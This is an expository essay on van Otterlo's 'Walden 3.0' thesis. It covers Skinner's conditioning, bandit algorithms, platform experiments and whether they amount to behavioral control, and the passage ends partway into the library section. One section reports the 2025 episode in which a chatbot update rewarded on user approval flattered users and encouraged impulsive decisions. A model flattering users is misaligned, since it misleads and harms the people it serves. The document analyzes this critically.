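# Martijn van Otterlo's "Walden 3.0": automated experimentation and behavioral control

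## Skinner's novel and van Otterlo's article

In May 2014 the Dutch artificial-intelligence researcher Martijn van Otterlo published "Automated Experimentation in Walden 3.0: The Next step in Profiling, Predicting ..." in the journal *Surveillance & Society*. The article is about algorithms that experiment on people as well as profile them. Profiling means inferring a person's traits or likely behavior from data about that person and others, as when a shop guesses from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. In automated experimentation, an algorithm varies what people see, measures their reactions and adjusts what it does next. Van Otterlo argued that such experimentation leads toward behavioral control, which means reliably steering what people do toward a goal someone else has set.

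*Walden Two*, a 1948 utopian novel by the American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–1990), describes a community that plans the conditioning of its members' behavior. Van Otterlo drew on the novel for his picture of such a society. "Walden 3.0" is his name for a digital society in which algorithms do the conditioning.

### Operant conditioning

Operant conditioning means changing how often a behavior occurs by changing what follows it. In the standard example, a hungry rat in a box presses a lever by accident, and a food pellet drops into a tray. Over the next hour, the rat presses more and more often. Skinner called the pellet a reinforcer, which he defined as anything that makes the behavior before it more frequent. The experimenter does not need to know what the rat wants or feels to apply this definition. If the pellets stop, the rat gradually stops pressing. If they come only occasionally,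 after an unpredictable number of presses, the rat presses fast and keeps going long after the food has run out.

Skinner's method depended on counting responses. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, an article for American Scientist, he conceded that the probability of a response is hard to observe and used its frequency as a practical measure. He also thought the results applied well beyond the Skinner box, to "the organism called man in the everyday world of human affairs", and in the novel he takes this for granted.

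Skinner preferred reward to punishment, mainly on practical grounds. In an experiment reported in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), he stopped feeding rats for pressing a lever, and for some of them he also made the lever slap their paws during the first minutes. The slapped rats pressed less for a while, but in the end they had pressed about as often as the others. Skinner concluded that punishment suppresses a behavior without removing it, and he came to think that it also breeds fear and resentment. Later experimenters who used strong electric shocks did get lasting suppression, so his conclusion was too general. But he kept his preference for reward and gave it to the founder of his fictional community.

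### The community in *Walden Two*

The narrator is Burris, a psychology professor. Two young men back from the war ask him about a former colleague, T. E. Frazier, who has started an experimental community in the countryside. Burris goes to see it with the two men, their girlfriends and a philosopher named Castle. For most of the book, Frazier shows them round and argues with Castle.

About a thousand people live there. Six Planners govern them for terms of at most ten years and choose their own successors from names that the Managers put forward. The Managers are specialists who each run a department, such as food, health or the dairy. Ordinary members elect neither group, and Frazier thinks that they do not miss it. *How we all got trapped in a Skinner Box* (2017), an essay on a personal blog, links this lack of interest in politics to the community having replaced large shared activities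 with individuals' niche interests.

Members use no money inside the community. Each owes 1,200 labor credits a year, or about four hours of work a day, and the Managers set how many credits an hour of each job earns. An hour of cleaning sewers earns more than an hour of tending flowers. When too few people sign up for a job, the Managers raise its rate, so they can fill unpleasant jobs without ordering anyone to do them.

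The conditioning is most deliberate with the children, whom the community raises together rather than in families. Frazier wants them to learn to tolerate frustration before they are six. At three or four, each child gets a lollipop coated in powdered sugar, so that a single lick would show, and may eat it later in the day if the sugar is intact. The teachers then help the children notice what makes waiting easier, such as putting the lollipop out of sight. In a later exercise, the children come home tired and hungry from a long walk and have to stand for five minutes in front of bowls of hot soup. In a harder version, they toss a coin, and the losers stand for another five minutes while the others eat. Castle is appalled. Frazier replies that children in ordinary life face the same annoyances at random, and too severely for some to bear, whereas his teachers begin with small ones and increase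 them only as fast as each child can tolerate.

Frazier insists that the community try out its customs and keep or drop them according to the results, and he isn't attached to any of these practices for its own sake. Many of the changes are small and domestic, such as staggering mealtimes to avoid crowds or redesigning the tea glasses so that people can carry them without spilling. One case comes close to a modern trial. To find out whether husbands and wives do better in separate bedrooms, the community asked willing couples to draw lots, gave some of them separate rooms and others a shared one, and had its psychologists follow them. Frazier reports that the couples with separate rooms were happier and more affectionate, and that most of the married members later moved to that arrangement. The trial is fictional, so Skinner could choose its outcome, but an internet company would call its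 design an A/B test, which shows two versions to randomly chosen groups and compares the results.

Castle's main objection is that all this amounts to despotism. Frazier replies, "I deny that freedom exists at all", and adds that his program would make no sense if it did. He claims that the members *feel* free. Force and threats make people aware that someone is controlling them, so they resist, whereas reinforcement changes what they want to do and gives them nothing to resist. The Planners have no police, and Frazier argues that any Planner who made people unhappy would lose power. Early in the visit, the guests see sheep grazing inside a fence made of string. The fence used to be electric, the sheep learned to keep away from it, and the lambs pick up the habit from their elders. This is an odd symbol for a community that has renounced punishment, since the sheep first learned to avoid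 the fence because it hurt them.

Castle goes home unpersuaded, and Burris turns back to join the community. Readers were similarly divided. According to the encyclopedia entry *Skinner, Burrhus Frederic*, those open to Skinner's ideas praised the novel highly, while those who disliked so mechanical an application of his theory to life criticized it harshly. Over the years, Skinner moved closer to Frazier's position. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he argued in his own voice that belief in free will stands in the way of a "technology of behavior" that could help solve problems such as war and overpopulation.

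### Van Otterlo's route to the subject

Van Otterlo came to surveillance from engineering. His entry in the MaRDI portal, an index of mathematical research, lists his 2009 work *The Logic of Adaptive Behavior*, which deals with how a program can make a series of decisions under uncertainty and improve as it goes. In 2012 he and Marco Wiering edited *Reinforcement Learning: State-of-the-Art*, a survey volume on that branch of machine learning. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which scores each outcome, and the program learns by trial which actions bring more reward over time.

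Reinforcement learning took the word "reinforcement" from the psychology of animal learning, so someone trained in the field would readily think of Skinner. In reinforcement learning, the program is in the position of the rat in Skinner's experiments, and a user's click may be its reward. In Walden 3.0, the user is in the rat's position too, and what the program shows the user is the user's reward. The program and the user shape each other's behavior, but only the program has a designer who chose what counts as a reward.

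Van Otterlo first wrote at length about how such methods affect people in "A machine learning perspective on profiling", a chapter in a 2013 book on privacy and due process. In *Ethics and the value(s) of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he recalls that until recently criticism of machine learning came mainly from social scientists and legal scholars, who worried about privacy, surveillance and discrimination. The Walden article appeared in 2014. The bibliography of *archives in liquid times* (2017), a Dutch collection to which he contributed, lists an unpublished 2014 position paper on broadening the concept of privacy that he prepared for an Amnesty International symposium.

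From about 2016 van Otterlo wrote chiefly on the ethics of algorithms, with libraries and archives as his main example. He asked what happens when software replaces librarians in deciding who finds what, and he proposed building the profession's code of ethics into the software. He never rejected his own field, reinforcement learning. In the 2018 article he calls it "an ideal model for computational ethics", arguing that a technique for optimizing toward a goal can in principle optimize toward a good one. His publication list in a database of computer-science authors, *Martijn van Otterlo*, includes a 2019 paper on using reinforcement learning and raw sensor data to personalize digital health interventions. Frazier would have approved of such a system, which tries things out on people and learns from their reactions in the hope of making them healthier.

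### The article of 2014

The article appeared in volume 12, issue 2 of *Surveillance & Society*, which was about big data surveillance. The political theorist Stuart Elden announced the issue on his blog on 16 May 2014. In June 2013, newspapers had begun publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had taken from the agency. They showed how much communications data the agency was collecting and how much it relied on internet companies to do so. People who studied surveillance connected these revelations with big data. In *Surveillance, Snowden, and Big Data*, published in another journal in July 2014, Lyon (2014) called the revelations "a perfect segue" into the problems of surveillance and big data.

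Other contributors to the issue also tied surveillance to intervention. *When big data meets dataveillance* (2014) examines how companies gather and use data for business ends, and defines dataveillance as the systematic monitoring of people through personal data systems "in order to regulate or govern their behavior". Klauser and Albrechtslund (2014), in *From self-tracking to smart urban infrastructures*, set out a research agenda that runs from people who log their own bodies to cities full of sensors. Mark Andrejevic and Kelly Gates, quoted in *From the Panopticon to the Snooper's Charter*, wrote that big data surveillance "is about intervening in that world based on patterns" that only those with the data and the computing power can see. Van Otterlo's own contribution was the experiment, in which the intervention itself collects data and the algorithm uses the result to choose the next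 intervention.

This account of van Otterlo's thesis relies on his 2018 report, *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias*, in which he returns to the theme and cites the article. He argues that algorithms that observe people and predict their behavior are developing into ones that also act on people and learn from their responses. Whoever sets the goal of such an algorithm could then steer people's behavior, and a society that runs on these algorithms would come to resemble the one Skinner imagined.

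The title lists three stages in order, namely profiling, predicting and control. They correspond closely to a classification van Otterlo used later, in which some algorithms describe a situation, others learn to predict, and others optimize by prescribing what to do. Surveillance comes last in the title, even though it is the source of the data. This order makes sense if control requires continued surveillance, because an algorithm needs data on how people react in order to learn.

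It is harder to tell how strong a claim he meant to make. In the 2018 report van Otterlo cites the article for the statement that algorithms mediating between people and knowledge "have unlimited means to manipulate us", but the examples around it support a weaker claim. He opens with Pokémon Go, the 2016 phone game that gets players to walk to real locations by placing virtual creatures there. By his figures it still had five million players a day in April 2017, and players had taken 144 billion steps while playing. Companies could pay to have more creatures near their premises to attract customers, and so many players went to one Dutch beach that residents objected. These examples show that a simple program can get many people to go to particular places, but the players had chosen to play, and the step count doesn't show how many of those steps they would have taken anyway.

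Another of van Otterlo's examples, closer to the article's concern, is Facebook's plan to predict from users' posts which of them might be suicidal. He imagines the message a friend might then receive, which puts the probability at 0.63 and asks the friend to keep an eye on the user. He contrasts this with a 2001 study by Juznic and colleagues, who sent "mystery shoppers" into public libraries with awkward requests, including one for information on committing suicide. Most of the librarians treated it like any other request for information. A librarian who does this answers the question and leaves the person alone, whereas the platform forms a judgment of the person and acts on it. A single warning to a friend is still only an intervention, though. It would become an experiment in van Otterlo's sense if the platform tried several warnings on different people, recorded what each group did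 next and kept the warning that worked best.

Other writers have read the article broadly. *Don't "research fast and break things"* (2022), a paper on the ethics of computational social science, cites it for the "feedback loops of digital surveillance, algorithmic manipulation, and behavioural engineering" that grew out of competition for users' attention.

The "3.0" in the title most naturally continues the series begun by Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* (1854) and Skinner's *Walden Two*. Thoreau's book describes two years living largely by himself in a cabin at Walden Pond in Massachusetts, as an experiment in how little a person needs. Frazier names his community after it because he too sees his project as an experiment in living. Unlike Thoreau, who experimented on himself, Frazier experiments on a thousand people, who know that they have joined an experimental community. The decimal point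 comes from software numbering, where a new whole number marks a major release, and it suits a version in which programs have taken over the work of the Planners and Managers. Website users, unlike Frazier's members, have not usually joined an experimental community, and most of them could not say which experiments they are in.

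## From profiling to automated experimentation

A website can profile its visitors or experiment on them without doing both. Van Otterlo treats experimentation as a step beyond profiling because a company can learn different things from each.

### What profiles leave out

A company usually profiles a person by applying statistical patterns found in many people's records. Van Otterlo's 2018 report cites Kosinski and colleagues, who could predict from people's Facebook likes whether they were gay or Muslim, and Youyou and colleagues, who found that computers often judged people's personalities better than their friends and family did. Both groups used existing likes, so they didn't have to show anyone anything new.

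A prediction estimates something nobody has observed yet, such as whether a subscriber who has finished nine crime series will start a tenth. It can be very accurate, but it forecasts what will happen if things carry on roughly as before. A company that wants to change what people do needs to know what difference its actions would make.

A shop might guess from customers' purchases that they are pregnant and send a diaper coupon to 1,000 of them. If 200 then buy diapers, this doesn't show that the coupon worked, because many of them would have bought diapers anyway. But if the shop had picked the 1,000 at random from 2,000 customers with that profile, and 120 of those without a coupon also bought diapers, it could attribute about 80 of the 200 sales to the coupon. The shop couldn't have learned this from the profile alone, since all 2,000 customers fit it.

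The shop's records are even less help with something it has never offered, such as a free talk with a midwife. An analyst can extrapolate, perhaps well, from how customers responded to similar offers, but the result is a guess until the shop makes the offer to someone. Still, the *Further commentary* in *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, acknowledges that the line between experimental and non-experimental data is blurrier than it looks. For example, if a printing fault had once kept half the coupons from going out, the shop's old records would contain a comparison nearly as good as a random one.

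### The loop

Companies mostly answer such questions with A/B tests. LeadDev's *Path to 10000 Experiments* (2025), a set of talk slides, uses a burrito company to show how ordinary these tests are. The company tests two social media posts, one in snowboarders' slang and one for parents with hungry children. It also tests whether an email should call the burritos tasty or nutritious, and whether half price works better than buy-one-get-one-free. It assigns the versions at random, so apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in what they saw. The slides also list automatic checks that traffic is balanced between the versions and that each person sees only one, since someone who saw both would belong to neither group.

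In a plain A/B test, people write the versions, wait for the result and decide what to do next. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues suggest in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) that companies' use of machine learning can amount to "human-driven RL", reinforcement learning in which engineers make some or all of the decisions. Automated experimentation replaces the engineers with a program, so the next trial can start as soon as the last visitor has reacted.

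Van Otterlo's standard example is web advertising, where a program tries various advertisements on individual users and uses their clicks to decide what to place next. He also mentions Netflix, which mixes fairly random suggestions with the personalized ones to see what happens. Another of his examples, the Robot Scientist, studies yeast rather than people. It forms hypotheses, tests them and analyzes the results without help. Liu (2015) argued in *Building behavioral experimentation engines* that similar methods, using online software and machine learning, offered a new way to study how people react and learn.

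The loop itself is short. Suppose a news site has two headlines for the same article. Of the visitors who see the first headline, 4% click on it, and 6% click on the second, but the site doesn't know this yet. Its program keeps a running estimate of each headline's click rate. When a visitor arrives, the program usually chooses the headline with the higher estimate, but 10% of the time it picks one at random. It shows the headline and records a reward of 1 for a click or 0 for no click. Then it corrects its estimate for that headline and chooses again for the next visitor. The correction follows this rule:

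Q(a) ← Q(a) + (r − Q(a))/n

Here *a* is the option the program chose, Q(a) is its estimate of the average reward from that option, *r* is the reward it just received, and *n* is the number of times it has shown the option, including this time. The arrow means the value on the right replaces the old estimate.

The term r − Q(a) is the error, the difference between the reward and the estimate, and the program adds one *n*th of it to the estimate. If a headline has had 2 clicks from 49 visitors, its estimate is about 4.1%. A click from the fiftieth visitor raises it to 6%, or 3 out of 50. The rule always gives the plain average of the rewards so far, because the first n − 1 rewards add up to (n − 1)Q(a), and adding *r* and dividing by *n* gives the right-hand side of the rule. The program therefore needs to store only an estimate and a count for each headline, not a record of each visitor.

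Without the random picks, the program could permanently stop showing the better headline. Suppose it begins by showing each headline ten times. If the better headline has a click rate of 6%, it will more often than not get no clicks in those ten showings, which leaves its estimate at zero. If the other headline has had even one click, its estimate will always stay above zero. A program that always chose the higher estimate would then never show the better headline again.

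### What the loop gains

If the site splits 10,000 visitors evenly between the headlines, it gets about 500 clicks, 200 from the first and 300 from the second. A program that has found the better headline shows it to 9,000 visitors and picks at random for the other 1,000, so about 9,500 see the better headline. That gives 570 clicks from the better headline and 20 from the worse one, a total of about 590. An editor who knew beforehand which headline was better would show it to everyone and get 600.

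The figure of 590 clicks overstates the program's performance because it leaves out the visitors needed to find the better headline. After 100 showings of each, the worse headline is still ahead about one time in five. Splitting all 10,000 visitors evenly is also a weak comparison, because the site could stop the test early. With 1,900 visitors per headline, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. If the site then shows the winner to everyone else, it ends up with about 560 clicks. After that it no longer picks headlines at random, whereas the program keeps losing about one click per thousand visitors for as long as it runs. The program makes most sense when the headlines or the readers' tastes keep changing, because the site then has to keep finding out which headline is better.

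Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best-paying slot machine in a row while losing money on the others. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business presents work on bandits as one way to get past the limits of A/B tests. The article also reports that the economist Susan Athey, at Microsoft's search engine Bing, noticed that experiments on how short-term changes affected users were poorly suited to studying advertisers, partly because it was unclear how long advertisers took to respond. The headline program would have the same limit, since updating after every click doesn't help it detect an effect that arrives a month later.

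Finding small differences also takes many people. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* gives an example in which one option succeeds 12% of the time and all the others 10%. The gap is two points, as with the headlines, and the design needed 23,810 subjects to settle on the best option. The design can also exaggerate the winner's success rate, because an option with a lucky run is more likely to reach the threshold that ends the trial. *Adaptive Experimental Design* (2021) adds that these methods may fail to settle on one option when several are effective. This matters little to a news site with two equally good headlines, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know exactly how well each one works.

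### Different headlines for different readers

So far the program has stored data only about its headlines, not about its visitors. Van Otterlo's 2013 chapter on profiling appears in *Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn*, a book partly about people's right to contest how profiling systems categorize them. Visitors in the headline experiment could not use that right, because the program does not categorize them.

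Profiling becomes useful again when visitors differ in which headlines they click on. Say half the visitors follow sports, and they click on the first headline 7% of the time and on the second 3%. The other half click on the first headline 1% of the time and on the second 9%. The averages are still 4% and 6%, so a program that uses only the averages will settle on the second headline for everyone. A program with separate estimates for the two groups will learn to show sports fans the first headline and everyone else the second. With the same share of random picks, it gets about 770 clicks from 10,000 visitors instead of 590.

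In the notation of the update rule, Q(a) becomes Q(s, a), where *s* stands for the program's data about the visitor. Profiling divides visitors into groups, so that the experiment can measure how each group reacts. The burrito company could test its two posts this way to see who responds to which, and it might find that many parents prefer the snowboarding one.

Finer profiles need more data. With 1,000 profiles and 20 headlines, the program must estimate 20,000 click rates. Even with a million visitors, each estimate will rest on about 50 showings and, at a click rate of 5%, two or three clicks. Real systems therefore use a statistical model that pools data from similar profiles, so what the program shows one person depends heavily on how others reacted. Van Otterlo objects that a solution that is good on average can nudge some users in the wrong direction. Finer profiles reduce this problem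 but don't remove it, since some sports fans will dislike the headline chosen for sports fans.

### Van Otterlo's ordering of algorithms

In his 2018 report, van Otterlo sorts algorithms into five classes by their agency, meaning roughly their capacity to act or exert power. Algorithms in the lowest class infer, which means they compute answers from the data as it is, as a search engine or database query does. Algorithms in another class learn, which means they find general patterns and use them to predict things that may not be in the data. He puts profiling in this class.

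Experimentation belongs to the third class, algorithms that optimize toward a reward, such as a sale or a new member. The next class up is algorithms with a physical presence, such as robots and networked sensors. The top class is superintelligence, algorithms that surpass human intelligence, though van Otterlo leaves most of that discussion aside.

Experimentation thus ranks one level above profiling, but a higher-level program isn't necessarily more complicated. The headline program learns with one line of arithmetic, while a system that recognizes faces may need a large neural network and still belong only to the learning class. Van Otterlo says that complexity only partially orders the classes, and he prefers autonomy as a more precise measure. He contrasts a spreadsheet that somebody operates with a care robot that gathers data, analyzes it and acts on it with little human interference.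 The headline program ranks above the face recognizer by that standard, because it chooses a headline for each visitor without anyone's approval. An A/B test whose results go to a manager is harder to place, because the manager makes many of the decisions.

The classes also overlap. Robots, for example, experiment when they handle objects to learn how the objects behave. Van Otterlo's library project, BLIIPS, was to combine the third class's experimentation with the fourth's equipment. It would use sensors and visitors' smartphones to turn a public library into a laboratory, where algorithms could improve services and perhaps increase borrowing.

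Van Otterlo thinks optimization and experimentation raise every ethical concern on his list, but his main questions are whether the digital world needs new forms of informed consent and who gets to define the reward function. He cites *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) for the point that online experiments are everywhere and often benefit their participants, and he doesn't regard all of them as harmful.

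### Current practice

A company no longer has to build its own system for running experiments. Martin Tingley, who heads experimentation for Windows at Microsoft and used to lead it at Netflix, discusses this change in Delphina's podcast episode *Beyond Online Experimentation* (2026). So many vendors now sell the tools that being able to experiment gives a company no advantage. Tingley sees people as the bottleneck and describes five levels of maturity leading toward software that optimizes itself. The headline program still needs an editor to write the headlines. Software that also generated its own versions could continuously test headlines no editor had thought of.

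Since Tingley presents this as a ladder for companies to climb, most had presumably not reached the top by March 2026. He is also cautious about experiments on Windows. In Delphina's transcript, he explains that changes to an operating system are harder to get to customers than changes to other services, and that the world depends too heavily on Windows for careless trials.

Digital marketing has moved further toward the automatic loop. In *Best of three worlds*, Fiez, Nassif and colleagues report that companies increasingly use adaptive experiments to run more tests or to spend less on each. They warn that the theory behind these methods mostly assumes stable conditions, which are rare in real markets. In an invented example, two equally good headlines each get clicks from 4% of visitors on weekdays and 8% at weekends. One headline does better early by luck, so by Saturday the program shows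 it to nearly everyone. It then collects most of the weekend clicks, and its average click rate rises well above the other's even though visitors don't prefer it.

With recommendations, the loop often runs more slowly. Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022 that social media sites still relied largely on static machine learning adapted to users' viewing histories, although Google was working on recommenders that used reinforcement learning. A static model doesn't learn from each click as it happens. But if the company retrains it on what people watched after seeing its recommendations, their reactions still affect later recommendations.

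Experimentation has also spread from websites to devices. Kaerlein (2022), in *Cultures of Experimentation*, argues that testing "becomes a feature of everyday life" when people routinely use smart devices that record how they use them. Aho (2025), in *Dataveillance, Design, and the Demise of Interpretive Flexibility*, describes how designers collect usage data remotely and keep adjusting the product after its release, which in Aho's view lets them discourage uses they did not intend. For example, an update may remove a new use that a customer has found for a device.

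## From experimentation to behavioral control

Learning that one headline gets 6% of readers to click and another 4% is far from controlling anyone. Van Otterlo does not set out every step between the two, but his 2018 report contains most of them. They can be reconstructed as four premises:

1. A platform can cheaply vary what each person sees and measure the response.
2. A program that is rewarded for a behavior will find what makes that behavior more frequent.
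3. Over time, some of what it finds works by changing people, where the rest merely suits the tastes they already have.
4. Someone else sets the reward, often without those people's knowledge.

The conclusion is that the platform reliably moves people toward someone else's goal, and so controls their behavior.

Van Otterlo's own version depends on two sets of rewards, the program's and the user's. In Pokémon Go, the creatures that reward the players also bring in money for the game's maker, Niantic. Van Otterlo calls this a "double optimization" and sees it as the basis for manipulating people's behavior. He says less about whether the players change or just get more of what they like, though his argument depends on this. Nobody would call it control when a waiter learns that a customer likes her coffee black and brings it that way.

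### A habit worth 44 clicks

Suppose an app has two ways of choosing posts for a new user and will stick with one of them for five sessions. Option A suits the user's current tastes and brings 6 clicks in each session, or 30 in all. Option B brings only 4 clicks in the first session, but it builds a habit that brings 10 in each of the other four, or 44 in all. A program that maximizes clicks in the first session picks A, but one that maximizes the total over all five picks B.

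It does not have to plan very far. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually sets a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A click in the second session counts as γ clicks, a click in the third as γ², and so on. The two options are then worth:

A: 6(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)

B: 4 + 10(γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)

B starts 2 clicks behind but gets 4 more clicks in each of the four later sessions, so its discounted total is higher when 4(γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) is more than 2, which happens once γ reaches about 0.34. Even a program that weights each session at 35% of the one before will therefore select B, which builds the habit.

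The headline program would miss such a delayed effect, but a company can find option B without reinforcement learning by running an ordinary A/B test for five sessions and comparing total clicks.

The numbers don't show what kind of habit it is. The program records 44 clicks whether option B is piano lessons or a game that works like a slot machine, both of which are dull at first. It doesn't need to represent habits, so it can change people without anyone at the company intending it. For the same reason, a platform's click records are poor evidence of whether people have changed. A better test is to alter what people see or do for a while, stop, and check whether they go back to how they were.

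### Evidence that programs can steer people

Platforms already do more than compare two versions of a page. *Barriers for Academic Data Science Research in the New Realm of Behavior*, by Greene, Martens and Shmueli, describes Facebook using behavioral data to predict and change how likely a user is to click a push notification. LinkedIn has used bandit programs to place advertisements, and Yahoo has used them to recommend news. According to the paper, platforms had only recently begun to use full reinforcement learning on their users, but laboratory studies had already used it to induce behavior chosen by the programs' designers.

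Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan ran a particularly clear study of this kind, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). People repeatedly chose between two options, either of which might give a small reward. A program decided when each option would give a reward, with the goal of making people prefer one of them. It had to assign both options the same number of rewards over 100 rounds, so it learned to place the other option's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose it. People picked the target option about 70% of the time. This is operant conditioning by a machine. But the participants had no other information and no reason to care which option they picked, which is rarely true of someone choosing a news source or a candidate.

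The best evidence on habits outside the laboratory comes from experiments that pay people to cut back. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid a random subset of about 2,000 American smartphone users to spend less time on social media and similar apps for three weeks. Those users cut their time by nearly an hour a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still spent about 19 minutes a day less than the others. Present use therefore seems to raise later use, as in option B. The study shows that there are habits a program could exploit, but because it did not vary any platform's algorithm, it does not show how far programs have created those habits.

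### Facebook's experiment and the dispute over consent

In June 2014, a month after van Otterlo's article, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues published an experiment on whether emotions spread through text alone. For a week in January 2012, they altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people. Some people saw fewer posts containing positive words and others fewer containing negative words, while comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in each group's own posts.

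People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by about one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative ones. The pattern reversed for people who saw fewer negative posts. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one person. It is also uncertain whether anyone's mood changed. The word-counting software was first tested on diaries and similar writing, as Puschmann and Bozdag point out, and status updates are much shorter. People may also write less cheerfully out of tact when their friends all seem to be having a bad week.

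The researchers fixed the experiment's rule for altering feeds in advance, and no program learned from people's responses how to make them sadder or happier. The experiment supports the premise that a platform can easily vary what people see and measure the response, but it is weak evidence of behavioral control.

The public reacted strongly to the study, though its effect was small. The Atlantic called it a "secret mood manipulation experiment", and some Facebook users wrote to Kramer about their depression. The researchers answered that they had added nothing to the feeds, that the missing posts were still on friends' pages, and that Facebook always filters the feed. By the company's figures, it picked roughly 300 of the 1,500 updates available to an average user. That defense depended on people knowing about the filtering, and most did not.

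Much of the argument was about whether accepting Facebook's terms of service counts as informed consent. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann thought it did not, because consent requires at least a description of the research and its foreseeable risks, someone to contact, and a way to opt out without penalty. Jeffrey Hancock, who co-wrote the study, thought asking beforehand was unrealistic because online experiments are so widespread, and proposed telling people afterward. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer warned that punishing Facebook for publishing would only lead companies to withhold their results.

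Puschmann and Bozdag found that defenders of the study weighed its benefits against its risks, whereas critics objected to researchers deciding on their own who would be the scientist and who the subject. The critics' objection doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so "only one word in a thousand" doesn't answer it. Asking the people concerned might help more. Straub, Burton and colleagues, in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, argue that review boards need newer guidelines that draw on public opinion.

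### Two experiments on X

Greene and colleagues complain that outside researchers effectively cannot study how platforms modify behavior, because they cannot see the algorithms or most of the data. Two teams have since found ways to study this on X, formerly Twitter.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days before the 2024 US election. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in the country as a whole. The shift is small, but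 in both groups it went in the direction the researchers had chosen in advance.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) tested X's real algorithm by randomly assigning nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions on several current issues became more conservative. For example, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. The researchers found no significant effect on which party users identified with or how they felt about the other side.

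Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not reverse the shift in opinion. According to the researchers, this was because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This is the best evidence here that a feed's effects on people can outlast it, although part of what lasted was the list of accounts they followed.

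It is less clear that X controlled anyone. If the algorithm ranks posts to increase engagement, as such algorithms generally do, the extra use served the company's goal, but the change in opinion may have been a by-product. Changing people's politics by accident is not control as defined here, though it could easily matter more than increasing their engagement.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

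Training a program on people's reactions can make it excessively agreeable, as happened with ChatGPT in 2025. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it, and the company released it.

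The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the reward, which was whether people liked the answers at the time. Rewarding the program for approval had produced behavior that increases approval. But OpenAI does not claim that ratings were the only cause, and its account contains no measurement of whether users changed. People at OpenAI decided to release the model and later to withdraw it, so the loop was not fully automatic. The withdrawal is also some evidence against control, since it followed loud complaints from the people whose approval the model was meant to win.

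### Is influence control?

Most of the measured effects are small, but a defender of van Otterlo can reply that small effects can add up to a lot on a very large platform. In 2010, Facebook showed about 61 million Americans a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. The researchers estimated that it produced close to 340,000 additional votes, including those of friends influenced indirectly, or about one for every 180 people who saw it. A version without the friends' pictures had no detectable effect on turnout. Nobody could have used the message to make a particular person vote, but someone who cared only about total turnout would have had good reason to use it again.

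Small effects might also build up over years of use, or fade as people get used to them. Experiments lasting ten days or seven weeks are too short to show which.

People can also leave, or resist. Van Otterlo expects resistance, and he mentions Uber drivers who try to work out how the company's algorithm assigns rides so that they can get the best ones. He also describes a journalist who "liked" everything Facebook showed him, and concludes that such algorithms are brittle when users behave in extreme ways. Few people will go to that much trouble, though, and leaving is hardest for those who have formed a habit, who most need to be able to leave. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. On that estimate, most use has other causes, so the freedom to leave is still worth something.

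Puschmann and Bozdag also report the defense that experiments benefit users. Christian Rudder, a founder of the dating site OkCupid, argued that no website really knows what it is doing and that websites find out by experimenting. In his example, OkCupid told some pairs that they were a 90% match when its algorithm had put them at 20%, and they exchanged nearly as many messages as good matches do. The result was useful to OkCupid, which had reason to doubt its algorithm, but these users had come to the site to avoid bad matches. Even when an experiment does help people, this only shows that its goal was good. The experiment can still be a form of control, as it would be if a doctor secretly conditioned patients to exercise for their own benefit.

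The hardest objection to answer is that influence is not control. Culture Digitally's *Are Surveillance Capitalists Behaviorists* (2020) disputes Shoshana Zuboff's account of technology companies as Skinnerian behaviorists. It calls them "behavioralists", who are content to guide individuals as long as the system as a whole behaves in a way they find useful. This description fits the voting experiment well. It also suggests where the argument goes wrong. Under the four premises, a program will find what increases a behavior, but the premises don't specify by how much or in whom, so they don't support the word "reliably", which appears only in the conclusion.

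The conclusion is often true if "control" refers to totals, since a platform with millions of users can raise clicks, time spent or turnout by a small and fairly predictable amount. Applied to individuals, the conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, except in tasks as simple as the one with two options. Companies may not even fully control their own systems. Greene and colleagues quote YouTube's data scientists on the "multiple agents in our system, many of which we do not have control over".

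### The library as a hard case

Van Otterlo's library project, BLIIPS, uses the method he warns about. He wanted the physical library to work like Google, so that visitors could type in a search and follow a phone to the right shelf. Visitors could also scan a book's cover to look it up in the catalog. The project borrowed ideas from shops, which study the routes customers take before a purchase. Guiding visitors requires locating the phone inside the building, and a paper on this by van Otterlo and Martin Warnaar won one of two distinguished paper awards at a machine learning conference, according to TU Delft's *Event report Benelearn 2017*.

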